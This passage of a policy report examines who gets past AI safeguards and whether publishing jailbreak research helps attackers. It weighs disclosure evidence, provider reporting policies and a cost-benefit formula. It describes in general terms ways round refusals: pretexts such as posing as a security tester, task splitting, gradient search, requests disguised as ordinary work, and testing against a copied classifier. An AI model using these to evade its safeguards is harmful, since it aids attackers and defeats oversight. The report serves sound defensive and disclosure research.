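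The change is greater in hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A user of such a model needs less hacking skill and less elaborate scaffolding than GTG-1002 did a year earlier. Getting past the safeguards then becomes a larger part of the difficulty, at least until a model with weaker safeguards can do the same work.

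OpenAI designed GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards to prevent a few catastrophic scenarios and to stop moderately skilled people and small groups with little money from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets. The company thinks that even mid-sized states and organised criminals lack some of the skills, staff and equipment needed for the worst attacks, and that the latest models don't necessarily make up for what they lack.

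### Why the records may miss the experts

Providers don't catch all attackers at the same rate, which can badly distort their estimates of how skilled attackers are. Suppose 900 novices and 100 experts misuse a model, and the provider catches half of the novices but only a tenth of the experts. Its records then show 450 novices and 10 experts, so experts appear to be about 2% of misusers when they are really 10%.

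The calculation is easier to adapt if it uses odds. If there is one expert for every nine novices, and the provider is only a fifth as likely to catch an expert as a novice, its records will show one expert for every 45 novices. Nobody knows how the two detection rates actually compare, because a provider can't count the people it has missed, so nobody can work backwards from its records to the true mix.

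Better detection can also make it look as if the attackers have changed. If the provider in the example starts catching a fifth of the experts, it will find 20 instead of 10, and their share of its records will nearly double to 4%, even though the same 1,000 people are still doing the same things. This could explain some of the increase from 33% to 56% in Anthropic's study, though that study measured risk, not expertise.

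Published cases may instead overstate attackers' skill. If a provider reports on all 10 experts it caught but only the 10 most interesting of many novices, half of the published cases will involve experts. The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report were hand-picked, so the report probably makes attackers look more skilled than the company's ban records would.

Experts aren't necessarily harder to catch. An expert who runs dozens of agents for a month leaves far more evidence than a novice who asks one question. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic, after looking into the claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, reviewed recent use of the model and found nobody who had got past its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous material. This is reassuring about careless users, but less so about anyone whose requests would pass as ordinary work in Anthropic's monitoring.

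### A rough estimate

Probably more than nine in ten people who get past a refusal use no special skill. They ask again, reword the question, paste in someone else's prompt or tell a simple lie. Confidence in this estimate is fairly high, mainly because ordinary users greatly outnumber everyone else. It is weak evidence about the people who do the most harm, so the table has a separate rating for each type of actor.

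The ratings are judgements based on the evidence available in late 2026. High confidence means about a nine in ten chance that a row is roughly right, medium means about two in three, and low means the row is little better than a guess.

| Type of actor | Getting past safeguards | Knowledge of the field | Building scaffolding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Low | Varies, and seldom matters | None | High |
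| Hobbyists who write jailbreaks | Medium to very high | Usually low in weapons and crime | Varies | Medium |
| Buyers of criminal AI services | Low | Low | None to low | Medium |
| Scammers and propagandists | Low, and seldom needed | High | Low to medium | Medium |
| Criminal hackers and hacktivists | Low to medium | Low to high | Low to high, and rising | Medium |
| State-backed hackers | At least low to medium | High | Medium to high | Low for safeguards, high for the field |
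| Weapons developers and biologists | Low to medium | High | Low to medium | Low |
| Lone attackers and people in crisis | Low | Low | None | Medium |

Hobbyists vary the most in skill, from people who adjust a prompt they found on Reddit to people who can break the best-defended models. The bounty results suggest that very few people can break those models. Many who can do so already work for, or collect bounties from, providers, government institutes or security firms.

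The ratings for weapons developers and biologists are based on a handful of cases from one provider. Most of the people in those cases were trained engineers and scientists. The published cases don't include a novice who wanted to build a biological weapon, and such a person would have a very different mix of skills.

The rating for state-backed hackers is the most likely to be wrong. Their known methods, lying and task splitting, take little skill. But a government that can pay people to find unknown flaws in software could also pay them to find jailbreaks, and it would have reason to save a good one for when a simple lie wouldn't work.

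## Does published jailbreak research help attackers?

Publishing a jailbreak helps attackers only if it leads to more harm than keeping it private would have. A criminal's use of a published jailbreak doesn't prove that publication increased the harm, because he might have done the same damage by telling the model he was a student.

Publishing a jailbreak adds harm when someone with harmful aims finds the method, in the original or in a copy, is able to use it, has no easier way of getting the same help, and succeeds before the provider blocks it. The chances of these multiply, so the total is small if any one of them is small. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people want a model's help with a serious crime. If a tenth of them see a new method, a fifth of those can use it, a tenth of those have no easier option and half of those succeed in time, publication adds one successful attacker.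 If the author had released a tool that anyone could run, it would have added five. Publication can also prevent harm by helping providers repair their models, and a full estimate would subtract the harm prevented.

On the evidence so far, ready-made prompts and tools probably give attackers some extra help, and academic papers probably give them very little. Nobody seems to have measured either effect directly for jailbreaks.

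### What attackers read

Some attackers read published jailbreaks and follow the work of security researchers. Google's January 2025 report described people pasting public jailbreaks into Gemini. Anthropic found that one suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters collective, while attacking particular companies, seemed to be collecting reports from HackerOne, a site through which companies pay researchers for finding flaws.

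Research can also reach attackers years later, once somebody has packaged it. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, hackers in the spring of 2026 were trying out a Claude add-on built from 85,000 cases that researchers had reported to WooYun, a Chinese bug bounty platform, between 2010 and 2016. Few hackers would have read that many reports, and the add-on let them use the material without doing so.

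No real attacker described so far is known to have used a jailbreak from an academic paper, but such use could go unnoticed. The accounts of the largest hacking campaigns don't cover how the hackers dealt with refusals. A provider's investigators can see what a user typed, but usually not where the user found it. A method can also spread from a paper to GitHub and then to a forum, losing its attribution along the way.

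A jailbreak's resemblance to a published technique doesn't prove that it was copied. Papers describe pretexts, invented roles and task splitting, and hackers use all three, but hobbyists were inventing characters for ChatGPT within weeks of its release. To trace a jailbreak to a paper, an investigator would need something distinctive, such as the paper's exact wording or a piece of its code.

### Papers, prompts and tools

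A published jailbreak may be an idea, a prompt or a program, and each helps different people. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain the most from publication because they are skilled enough to apply a piece of research but not skilled enough to have discovered it themselves.

Different forms of publication help people of different ability. A strong scientific idea mainly helps very capable people who couldn't quite have thought of it themselves. Code helps less capable people, since an expert could have written it after reading the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe's extreme example is a software flaw published with ready-made attack code, which even a novice can run.

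A jailbreak prompt resembles the software flaw in this respect. For the best-defended models, finding a universal jailbreak can take an expert hours or days, while pasting one takes seconds. Nearly everybody could therefore use a prompt that works on such a model but could not have found it themselves. A paper that explains only why the safeguards failed would help far fewer people, because readers still have to turn the explanation into a working jailbreak, and many who can do that could have found one themselves.

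Attackers' use of public hacking tools supports the idea that ready-made material spreads. Google saw a suspected China-linked group use the public tools Hexstrike and Strix against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike automatically chose which scanning program to use next, and ran alongside a memory system that kept a running map of the target. Strix used several agents to look for flaws and check that they were real. The French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate searched Android apps with TruffleHog, a free program for finding passwords left in code, which security teams also use to find their own leaks.

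Anthropic also names PentAGI, a public framework that supplies much of the scaffolding an automated attack needs, but the remark doesn't describe a particular criminal using it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported how GTG-1002 automated its attacks, and it says that by September 2026 this method had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. The 2025 report could have helped to spread the idea, but it is hard to say how much. Anyone who uses coding agents at work might have thought of it, and by September 2026 public frameworks were offering it ready-made.

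These tools organise the work of an attack, but none of them is a jailbreak, and most still have to send requests to a model that may refuse. They are good evidence that attackers adopt free software that saves them effort, but only indirect evidence of what attackers would do with a published jailbreak.

### Easier ways in

Before ChatGPT made jailbreaks popular, researchers had already noticed that their attacks differed from real ones. They had spent years studying how to fool machine-learning systems such as spam filters and malware detectors. Many of their attacks use gradients, which are calculations of how each small change to an input would alter the system's output. An attacker with the gradients can choose changes that cause a mistake. Some jailbreak papers use the same mathematics to search for text that makes a language model comply.

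Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics rather than the gradient-based attacks that academics study, and that companies have therefore given little priority to defending against the academic attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved gradients. They also asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses machine learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts.

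Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others closely and found tricks that had been known for decades. These still worked on a modern detector, so the people who made the pages had no reason to learn harder ones.

The study looked only at pages the detector couldn't classify confidently, so it would have missed pages that fooled the detector completely, which are what a good gradient attack would produce. In their conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". More than three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites them for the lack of any confirmed case in network security, but it repeats their finding without a new search.

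They also found that researchers measure the effort an attack takes in a way that criminals probably wouldn't. Papers usually count how many times the attacker has to query the system. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team submitted its answer first and the winning team submitted last, so a criminal who values his time might prefer the third-placed team's method. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

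Where the jailbreak method is known, attackers have usually lied to the model, split up the task or switched to another model. A clever new method would have given them another option, but they had little need for one.

This could change as the easy options disappear. If every capable model had strict classifiers, people like the bird flu researcher would have fewer alternatives, and a published universal jailbreak would be much more useful to them. Attackers' observed preference for simple methods therefore partly reflects how many of those methods still work.

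Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set aside the argument that publishing a method makes no difference because another team will soon publish it. That could be true of a single paper, but they argue that if every team reasons this way, all of them publish and the method becomes public without any one team being at fault. They suggest that researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do. Researchers would then be judging the combined effect of their work, which could be large even if each paper's effect is close to zero.

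### Who gets there before the fix

Attackers have limited time to use a public method on a model that a provider runs. By late 2024, public jailbreaks often worked for only days, and papers take much longer to write. If researchers warn the provider first, the exact prompts in a paper may have stopped working by the time anyone reads it.

A provider that blocks the exact prompts in a paper hasn't necessarily fixed the weakness they exploit. Light rewording can make a blocked prompt work again, and readers can learn what to reword from a paper that explains the weakness. Other providers may be slower to respond, or may never hear from the researchers. A jailbreak for an open-weight model works indefinitely, though anyone who can retrain the model doesn't need one.

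In software security, researchers can date both attack code and defenses, and the defenses don't always come first. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined serious flaws that attackers are known to have used and for which demonstration code is public. The code typically appeared 12 days after the flaw became public. For 33 flaws that the team studied more closely, demonstration code was available a median of 22 days before anyone published a rule for detecting the attack.

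### What software security has measured

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish software flaws. They have better data than people who study jailbreaks, because public databases give most flaws a number and a date, and sensors around the world record attempts to exploit them.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) ran an early test in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* They recorded traffic to 14 honeypots in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Honeypots are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so nearly any traffic reaching them is suspicious. The team matched the traffic to known signs of attack on 328 flaws, chosen at random from a public database, and found attacks on only 44.

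The team sorted the flaws into secret ones, published ones without a fix, and those with a fix. The secret flaws all became public later, so the researchers could look back at attacks on them. They then compared the change in attacks on published flaws from one period to the next with the change for flaws that were still secret. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affects both groups, such as a general rise in hacking. By this measure, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. A regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws gave an increase of about 0.11.

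The larger figure is fragile because it averages eight comparisons, and the first three account for almost all of it. The other five average about zero. The biggest contribution came mainly from a drop in attacks on secret flaws, from 2.38 a day to 0.11, rather than a rise in attacks on published ones. The smaller figure is more believable, though it too is based on 44 attacked flaws and on computers that nobody had a particular reason to target.

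Fixes also gave attackers information. When a flaw became public together with its fix, the first attack came after 16 days on average, and after 40 days when there was no fix. An attacker can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. The operator of exploit_agent did this with AI more than twenty years later. A provider that blocks a jailbreak reveals much less, because outsiders can't read its safeguards.

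In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used a far larger sample, with records from 11 million Windows computers that ran Symantec's security software. They started with publicly known flaws, found the malicious files that exploited them, and searched the records for each file's first download. For 18 flaws, at least one file had appeared before the flaw became public. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the 18 reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased up to 100,000-fold.

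Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone would predict this pattern. A few skilled groups knew about each flaw for months and used it sparingly, and others joined in once it was public. But the study compares the same flaws before and after disclosure, without a comparison group of similar undisclosed flaws, so it can't show how much of the increase came from disclosure. Some attackers would presumably have learned of the flaws anyway. The method also depends on files that Symantec eventually learned to recognise, which probably makes early attacks harder to find than later ones. The figure of 100,000 is the top of the range.

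Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that full disclosure of security flaws made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets than limited disclosure did. The total number of attacks didn't change, but earlier attacks can do more damage because fewer people have installed the fix. The effect of full disclosure was larger when many flaws were becoming public at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked defenders.

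Other researchers ask whether attackers favour flaws with published attack code. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, built a system that predicts which flaws attackers will exploit in the next 30 days, and whether public code exists is one of its 1,477 inputs. Of 192,035 known flaws, 24,133 had public code and 12,243 had recorded attacks between mid-2016 and the end of 2022. Even if every attacked flaw had public code, nearly half of the flaws with code would have no recorded attack in that time.

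Prediction also doesn't establish causation. Researchers like to write code for flaws in popular software, and attackers like to target it, so flaws with published code would be attacked more often even if no attacker read the code.

Mistakes in the records can exaggerate the connection further. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, looked at 3,758 flaws with evidence of real attacks and found a dated public exploit for only 36.4%. They also discovered that one source had recorded the publication of attack code as an attack. This error accounted for 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement. A researcher who missed it would have concluded that attacks began the day the code came out.

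The newest evidence comes from a sudden increase in published software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding such flaws, and they began to publish many more. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used this increase to test whether publishing more flaws leads to more attacks, partly by comparing these companies with 26 large companies outside China that didn't yet have the model.

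Relative to those companies, the number of flaws with public attack code rose by about two-thirds, but the number that attackers exploited stayed at about 6.5 a month. The new flaws looked about as dangerous as the old ones, with similar ratings from the prediction system that Jacobs and colleagues describe. Mosk argues that a longer list of flaws doesn't mean more attacks, because attackers have limited time and choose the most profitable ones.

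If that is right, it matters for jailbreaks, because a criminal who already has one that works gains little from a second. But the numbers are small, so Mosk can rule out a doubling in exploited flaws but not a moderate rise. The comparison also covers only the first couple of months, and it counts the flaws attackers used, not the victims of each one. The companies were fixing the flaws as quickly as before, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when someone publishes a weakness that nobody can fix.

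### Does the comparison hold for jailbreaks?

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper partly because AI researchers were borrowing conclusions from software security. In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest versions of its text generator GPT-2 and released them in stages. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI's critics used the same vocabulary to argue for releasing everything. Two master's students built and published their own version to show that holding it back was pointless, and one of them noted that software researchers often wait only about a month before making a flaw public.

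Shevlane and Dafoe reply that publishing software flaws is often safe for reasons that don't apply everywhere. Programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers would also have found many of the flaws themselves. Where these conditions don't hold, publication helps attackers more than defenders. In 2003, for example, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

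Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI research to be more like research on locks, because AI often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant share of cases. They considered only security, not the wider benefits of open science.

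They were writing about what people could do with AI, before jailbreaks of chatbots existed, so their conclusion doesn't apply directly to them. Some of their conditions favour publishing jailbreaks. A provider controls its own model and can change the safeguards for every user at once, which is faster than a software update. It also has staff to work on the problem and can often detect people who try the method.

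A bigger difficulty is that blocking a pretext can also affect honest people who give the same reasons, whereas a programmer can correct a faulty line of code without affecting anything else. The lie about being a security tester resembles the fake telephone voice, since both exploit a kind of trust that people would miss if it were gone. Publishing that lie makes little difference, however, because anyone can think of it.

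The software comparison works best for a specific technical weakness that the provider can fix, such as a way of disguising text from a classifier, and worst for a general weakness that many models share and nobody knows how to repair. If someone published an easy way to exploit a general weakness like that, the attacks might look more like those in Bilge and Dumitras's data than those in Mosk's.

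Publishing a defence can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe cite researchers who built Grover, a program that writes fake news, and a detector for its output. When the researchers used the detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to catch, though the detector improved after training on many of them. An attacker with a copy of a provider's classifier could similarly test jailbreaks in private until one got through.

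### A study that could settle it

A provider could measure the effect of publication by counting how many people try a method before and after it becomes public, and comparing the change with that for a similar method that stays private. The comparison is needed because jailbreaking may be increasing anyway. Arora and colleagues used secret flaws for the same purpose.

Suppose researchers privately report two jailbreaks that work about equally well on the same model. The provider trains software to recognise both in its records, and a coin toss decides which one the researchers publish first. The records might look like this four weeks before and four weeks after publication, using invented numbers.

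| Accounts | Four weeks before | Four weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried the published method | 40 | 400 | +360 |
| Tried the unpublished method | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Tried the published method for serious harm | 4 | 12 | +8 |
| Tried the unpublished method for serious harm | 4 | 6 | +2 |

The unpublished method gained 20 accounts without publicity, so publication brought in about 340 of the published method's 360. Most of these would be journalists, curious people and researchers checking the result. By the same subtraction, publication added six accounts whose users wanted help with something seriously harmful.

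Those six could easily be chance. Small counts vary from month to month by roughly their square root, so the uncertainty in the result is about the square root of 4 + 12 + 4 + 6, or 5.1, which is nearly as large as the effect. If the provider repeated the test with ten pairs of jailbreaks and got the same average, the uncertainty in that average would be about 1.6, and the effect would be clear.

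The provider would then have to find out what the six people would have done without the publication. Their account histories might show that five had already been getting the same help by posing as security testers. In that case, publication changed the method those five used but created only one new attacker. Counting only uses of the published method would then overstate the harm by a factor of six.

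Leaving a dangerous jailbreak working for the sake of an experiment would be wrong. The provider could instead block both methods at the start, keep counting attempts, and run the blocked requests on an isolated copy of the model to see which would have succeeded. The count would be too low, because people stop trying a method once they see that it fails, but the provider could correct for some of this by looking mainly at each account's first attempt.

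Several other things could distort the result. If the provider's staff read the paper and improve their detection, they will find more attempts even if the true number hasn't risen, so they should use the same detection software from before publication until the study ends. A new model released in the same month could attract people to one method and not the other. The unpublished method could also leak, or readers might adapt the published method into something close to it, which would raise the comparison count and hide part of the effect.

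Without the coin toss, the choice of which methods to publish would be a serious problem. Researchers tend to publish their most striking results, which attackers might have discovered sooner than other methods even without publication, and a provider might agree to publication only for methods it can easily block.

One provider's records would also miss anyone who read the paper and tried the method on a competitor's model or an open-weight one. This gap could be large, given how readily the biologists' platform switched providers. Several providers would have to run the same count, and even that would miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

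Providers already keep much of the data they would need. Anthropic, for instance, stores Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, which is just long enough for each four-week count if its staff complete the first count before the records expire. The same design could also compare forms of publication: a coin toss could decide whether a paper appears with its prompts and code or with only a description of the method.

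## What does this mean for deciding what to publish?

Besides publishing everything or keeping quiet, a researcher who finds a jailbreak can report it privately to the provider, wait for a fix before publishing, publish her results without the prompts, or share the prompts and code only with researchers she has vetted. Which of these options are practical depends partly on the provider.

### Between full release and silence

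A private report lets the provider act before attackers learn of the method. The law firm Burges Salmon says that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and its findings also led to fixes.

Government testers work closely with the company, but a lone researcher may not know whom to write to. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but he got only an automated reply.

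Reporting findings privately can still have public consequences. Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic before the US government restricted Fable 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly discussed them with US officials too. Anthropic then trained a classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

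Delayed publication means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a deadline. In software security, researchers traditionally gave a company a few months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and could still warn other affected companies during that time.

By publishing results without prompts, researchers can show the public how well safeguards work while giving attackers little to copy. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then reworked with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The team published an overall grade for each model but withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. They feared misuse, and also that developers would train their models to recognise published prompts, which would raise their scores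 without making the models much safer.

This approach has drawbacks. The team published results by topic only as averages across all eight models, so a school choosing among them could see which held up best overall, but not which was most likely to give way on self-harm. Outsiders also can't easily check the work. The team keeps its full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, but the only review it mentions is by one of MLCommons' own members.

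*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards weaken over several turns of conversation, leaves out the exact prompts that worked but offers them to researchers who ask. The stated reason is that the exact wording could help attackers while adding little for other researchers. No provider got a warning before publication, on the grounds that the general tactics, such as claiming an academic purpose, were already well known. That is a weak reason not to email providers, who might still want to know which wordings get past their current safeguards.

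### What providers allow

Most AI companies don't invite reports of jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies as of August 2025. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting security flaws of any kind. The policies mentioned jailbreaking 11 times, and only three companies accepted reports of it.

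Google's reasons were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense for a programme meant to protect customers from intruders, but it leaves out anyone the user goes on to harm.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, as of August 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their programmes. Google relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method or to learn whether anyone had read the report.

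OpenAI accepts reports of some jailbreaks. Its public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, generally excludes them, but the company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy. OpenAI also runs a private programme for biology, and in July 2026 it doubled that programme's reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that covers all their prompts and findings.

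Anthropic's disclosure rules depend on the subject. The public bounty terms it posted in May 2026 exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them. Its private programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has an NDA that covers even jailbreaks the company has fixed. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic opened a third route, for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected providers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

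Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open about hacking because of government pressure, not because hacking is less dangerous. They may be right, although a leaked biology jailbreak could do damage that is harder to undo.

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a researcher who has signed one provider's NDA may not be free to warn the others. The agreements are unclear on this.

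### What the law protects

Testing safeguards often breaks a provider's terms of use, so well-meaning researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that the implicit threat of a ban discourages safety research.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the country's main anti-hacking law. But CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, as saying that this "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers.

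Some companies offer researchers their own legal protections. Anthropic's public bounty terms, for example, rule out legal action against researchers who follow them in good faith, but Anthropic alone decides who qualifies. Because the same terms exclude jailbreaks, it is unclear whether someone who finds one is protected.

In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a voluntary safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms, and to support them if someone else sues them. The safe harbor covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests one jailbreak on five providers' models needs the same promises from all five.

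### The case for openness

Supporters of openness argue that attackers already have substitutes, such as a simple lie or a weaker model, while defenders often don't know what attackers know. Ackles and Whitson gave this reason for quoting a Claude jailbreak in their paper. They worried that connecting such prompts with research on coercive control, a pattern of abuse in relationships, might make the prompts more effective. But the jailbreak was already circulating freely among hobbyists, and few others had studied it, so they decided that security researchers would gain more than attackers. They also couldn't make their argument without quoting the text.

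Their reasoning is convincing for the text, which anyone could find on a popular forum, but less convincing for their explanation of why the text works, which was new.

Anthropic notes that security experts have long believed defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find software flaws and disclose them responsibly, which gives some support for openness. Only a model's provider can fix a jailbreak, but a business that uses the model can add its own checks or switch to another model.

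The public also has an interest in knowing how often safeguards fail. Providers grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own models, often by rules they don't publish, and a low grade is better for their reputation. If researchers can't discuss even jailbreaks that a provider has fixed, officials and customers have to rely on the provider's account. Publication can also pressure a company that ignores private reports.

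### The case for restraint

People who favour restraint in publishing worry more about the rare reader who could do enormous harm than about the typical one. Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm that could follow. They don't expect ever to publish results for individual models on weapons of mass destruction, where a lack of knowledge may be what holds attackers back.

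The team plans to be more open about child sexual exploitation. Child-safety experts told the team that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so it intends to publish them once it can give margins of error. Even on a subject this sensitive, researchers can withhold the prompts and still publish the results.

Some dangerous groups may already be looking for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, trains members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attack planning. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. If the reports are accurate, ready-made prompts could save such a group a lot of work, though nothing in this account shows that Boko Haram has used published research.

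How long a jailbreak takes to fix also matters. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that exploits something basic to the model that will take a long time to fix. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and cites this as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for them. If Google is right, that is also a good reason not to publish them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

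### The case for coordinated reporting

A third group wants to improve private reporting. One jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but a provider that receives a report doesn't automatically pass it on. In 2025, Longpre and others called for a new system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Piao and colleagues sum up such proposals as standard report forms, legal protection for researchers, and a way to relay reports to every company in the supply chain.

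Some of the same researchers have since built a prototype system for reporting flaws in AI. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One form had seven fields and another had 53. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

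Their tool, FLARE-AI, requires as few as six pieces of information and produces one report for every organisation the researcher selects. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. The university says its experts will review reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. When the tool came out in July 2026, though, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

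Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak and alert all affected providers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After giving providers a limited time to fix the problem, the clearinghouse would pay the researcher a bounty and help her publish. Gleave has a professional stake in this kind of work because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for providers and governments.

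Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that in 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI welcomed bounty programmes for jailbreaks, but warned that sorting through the reports could be expensive. They left open how public the programmes should be.

A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks that criminals and governments would want to steal. It would also need the cooperation of providers, whose lawyers may worry that a written record of known dangers could help people sue them. But if it worked, providers could fix a flaw in every affected model before the public heard of it, and no provider could keep the flaw secret forever.

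### A rule for comparing harms

A simple formula helps to show where these positions disagree:

Added harm = N × a × s × h

N is the number of would-be attackers, and a is the share of them who adopt the method because of the publication and get it to work. Of those adopters, s is the share who have no substitute, and h is the average harm that each adopter without a substitute then does.

The researcher should compare this with the harm that an earlier fix would prevent. Suppose that K attackers would have found the method without her help, and that publishing it leads to a fix in time to stop them. If they resemble the other attackers, the harm prevented is K × s × h.

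Since s and h appear in both amounts, they determine how much the decision matters. Publication does more harm than good if N × a is larger than K. In reality, people who can find a jailbreak themselves are probably more skilled, so each may do more harm and have more substitutes.

K should include only people whom a private report wouldn't have stopped. If the provider would have fixed the flaw just as quickly after an email, the fix isn't a benefit of publication.

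The value of s also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been severe. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner can find Log4Shell. When Anthropic said in the Fable 5 dispute that weaker models could do the same, it was in effect saying that s was close to zero.

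### Two worked cases

All the numbers in this table are invented. In the biology column, h is based on each attacker having a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage.

| | Scam writing | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers (N) | 10,000 | 200 |
| Share who adopt the method (a) | 5% | 5% |
| Share of those with no substitute (s) | 1% | 80% |
| Average harm each then does (h) | $20,000 | $100 million |
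| **Added harm** | **$100,000** | **$800 million** |
| Attackers an earlier fix would stop (K) | 800 | 1 |
| **Harm avoided** | **$160,000** | **$80 million** |

In the scam case, 500 people adopt the method, but 495 could have written their messages without it. The fix achieves little for the same reason. Publication prevents $60,000 more harm than it causes, which is tiny if the 10,000 scammers take $200 million in total. The researcher can reasonably decide on other grounds, such as whether colleagues need the prompts to check her results.

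In the biology case, publication adds $800 million in harm and prevents $80 million. A private report could prevent the same $80 million without adding the $800 million, as long as the provider acted on it.

### Which assumption changes the answer

Changing s makes the decision more or less important but doesn't reverse it. Suppose nearly all the would-be biological attackers could switch to a competitor's model, so that s falls from 80% to 1%. The added harm drops to $10 million and the harm avoided to $1 million. Publication still does $9 million more harm than good, because h is so large. Where a single success would be catastrophic, showing that most attackers have substitutes isn't enough to justify publication.

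The answer reverses if the most dangerous attackers don't need anyone else's jailbreak. Suppose most of the 200 belong to well-funded teams with their own experts, so thirty would have found the method on their own before a later fix, and only two adopt it because it was published. Publication then causes $160 million in harm and prevents $2.4 billion, 15 times as much. The number who would find the method on their own is the hardest to estimate, because little is known about how good state-backed groups are at jailbreaking.

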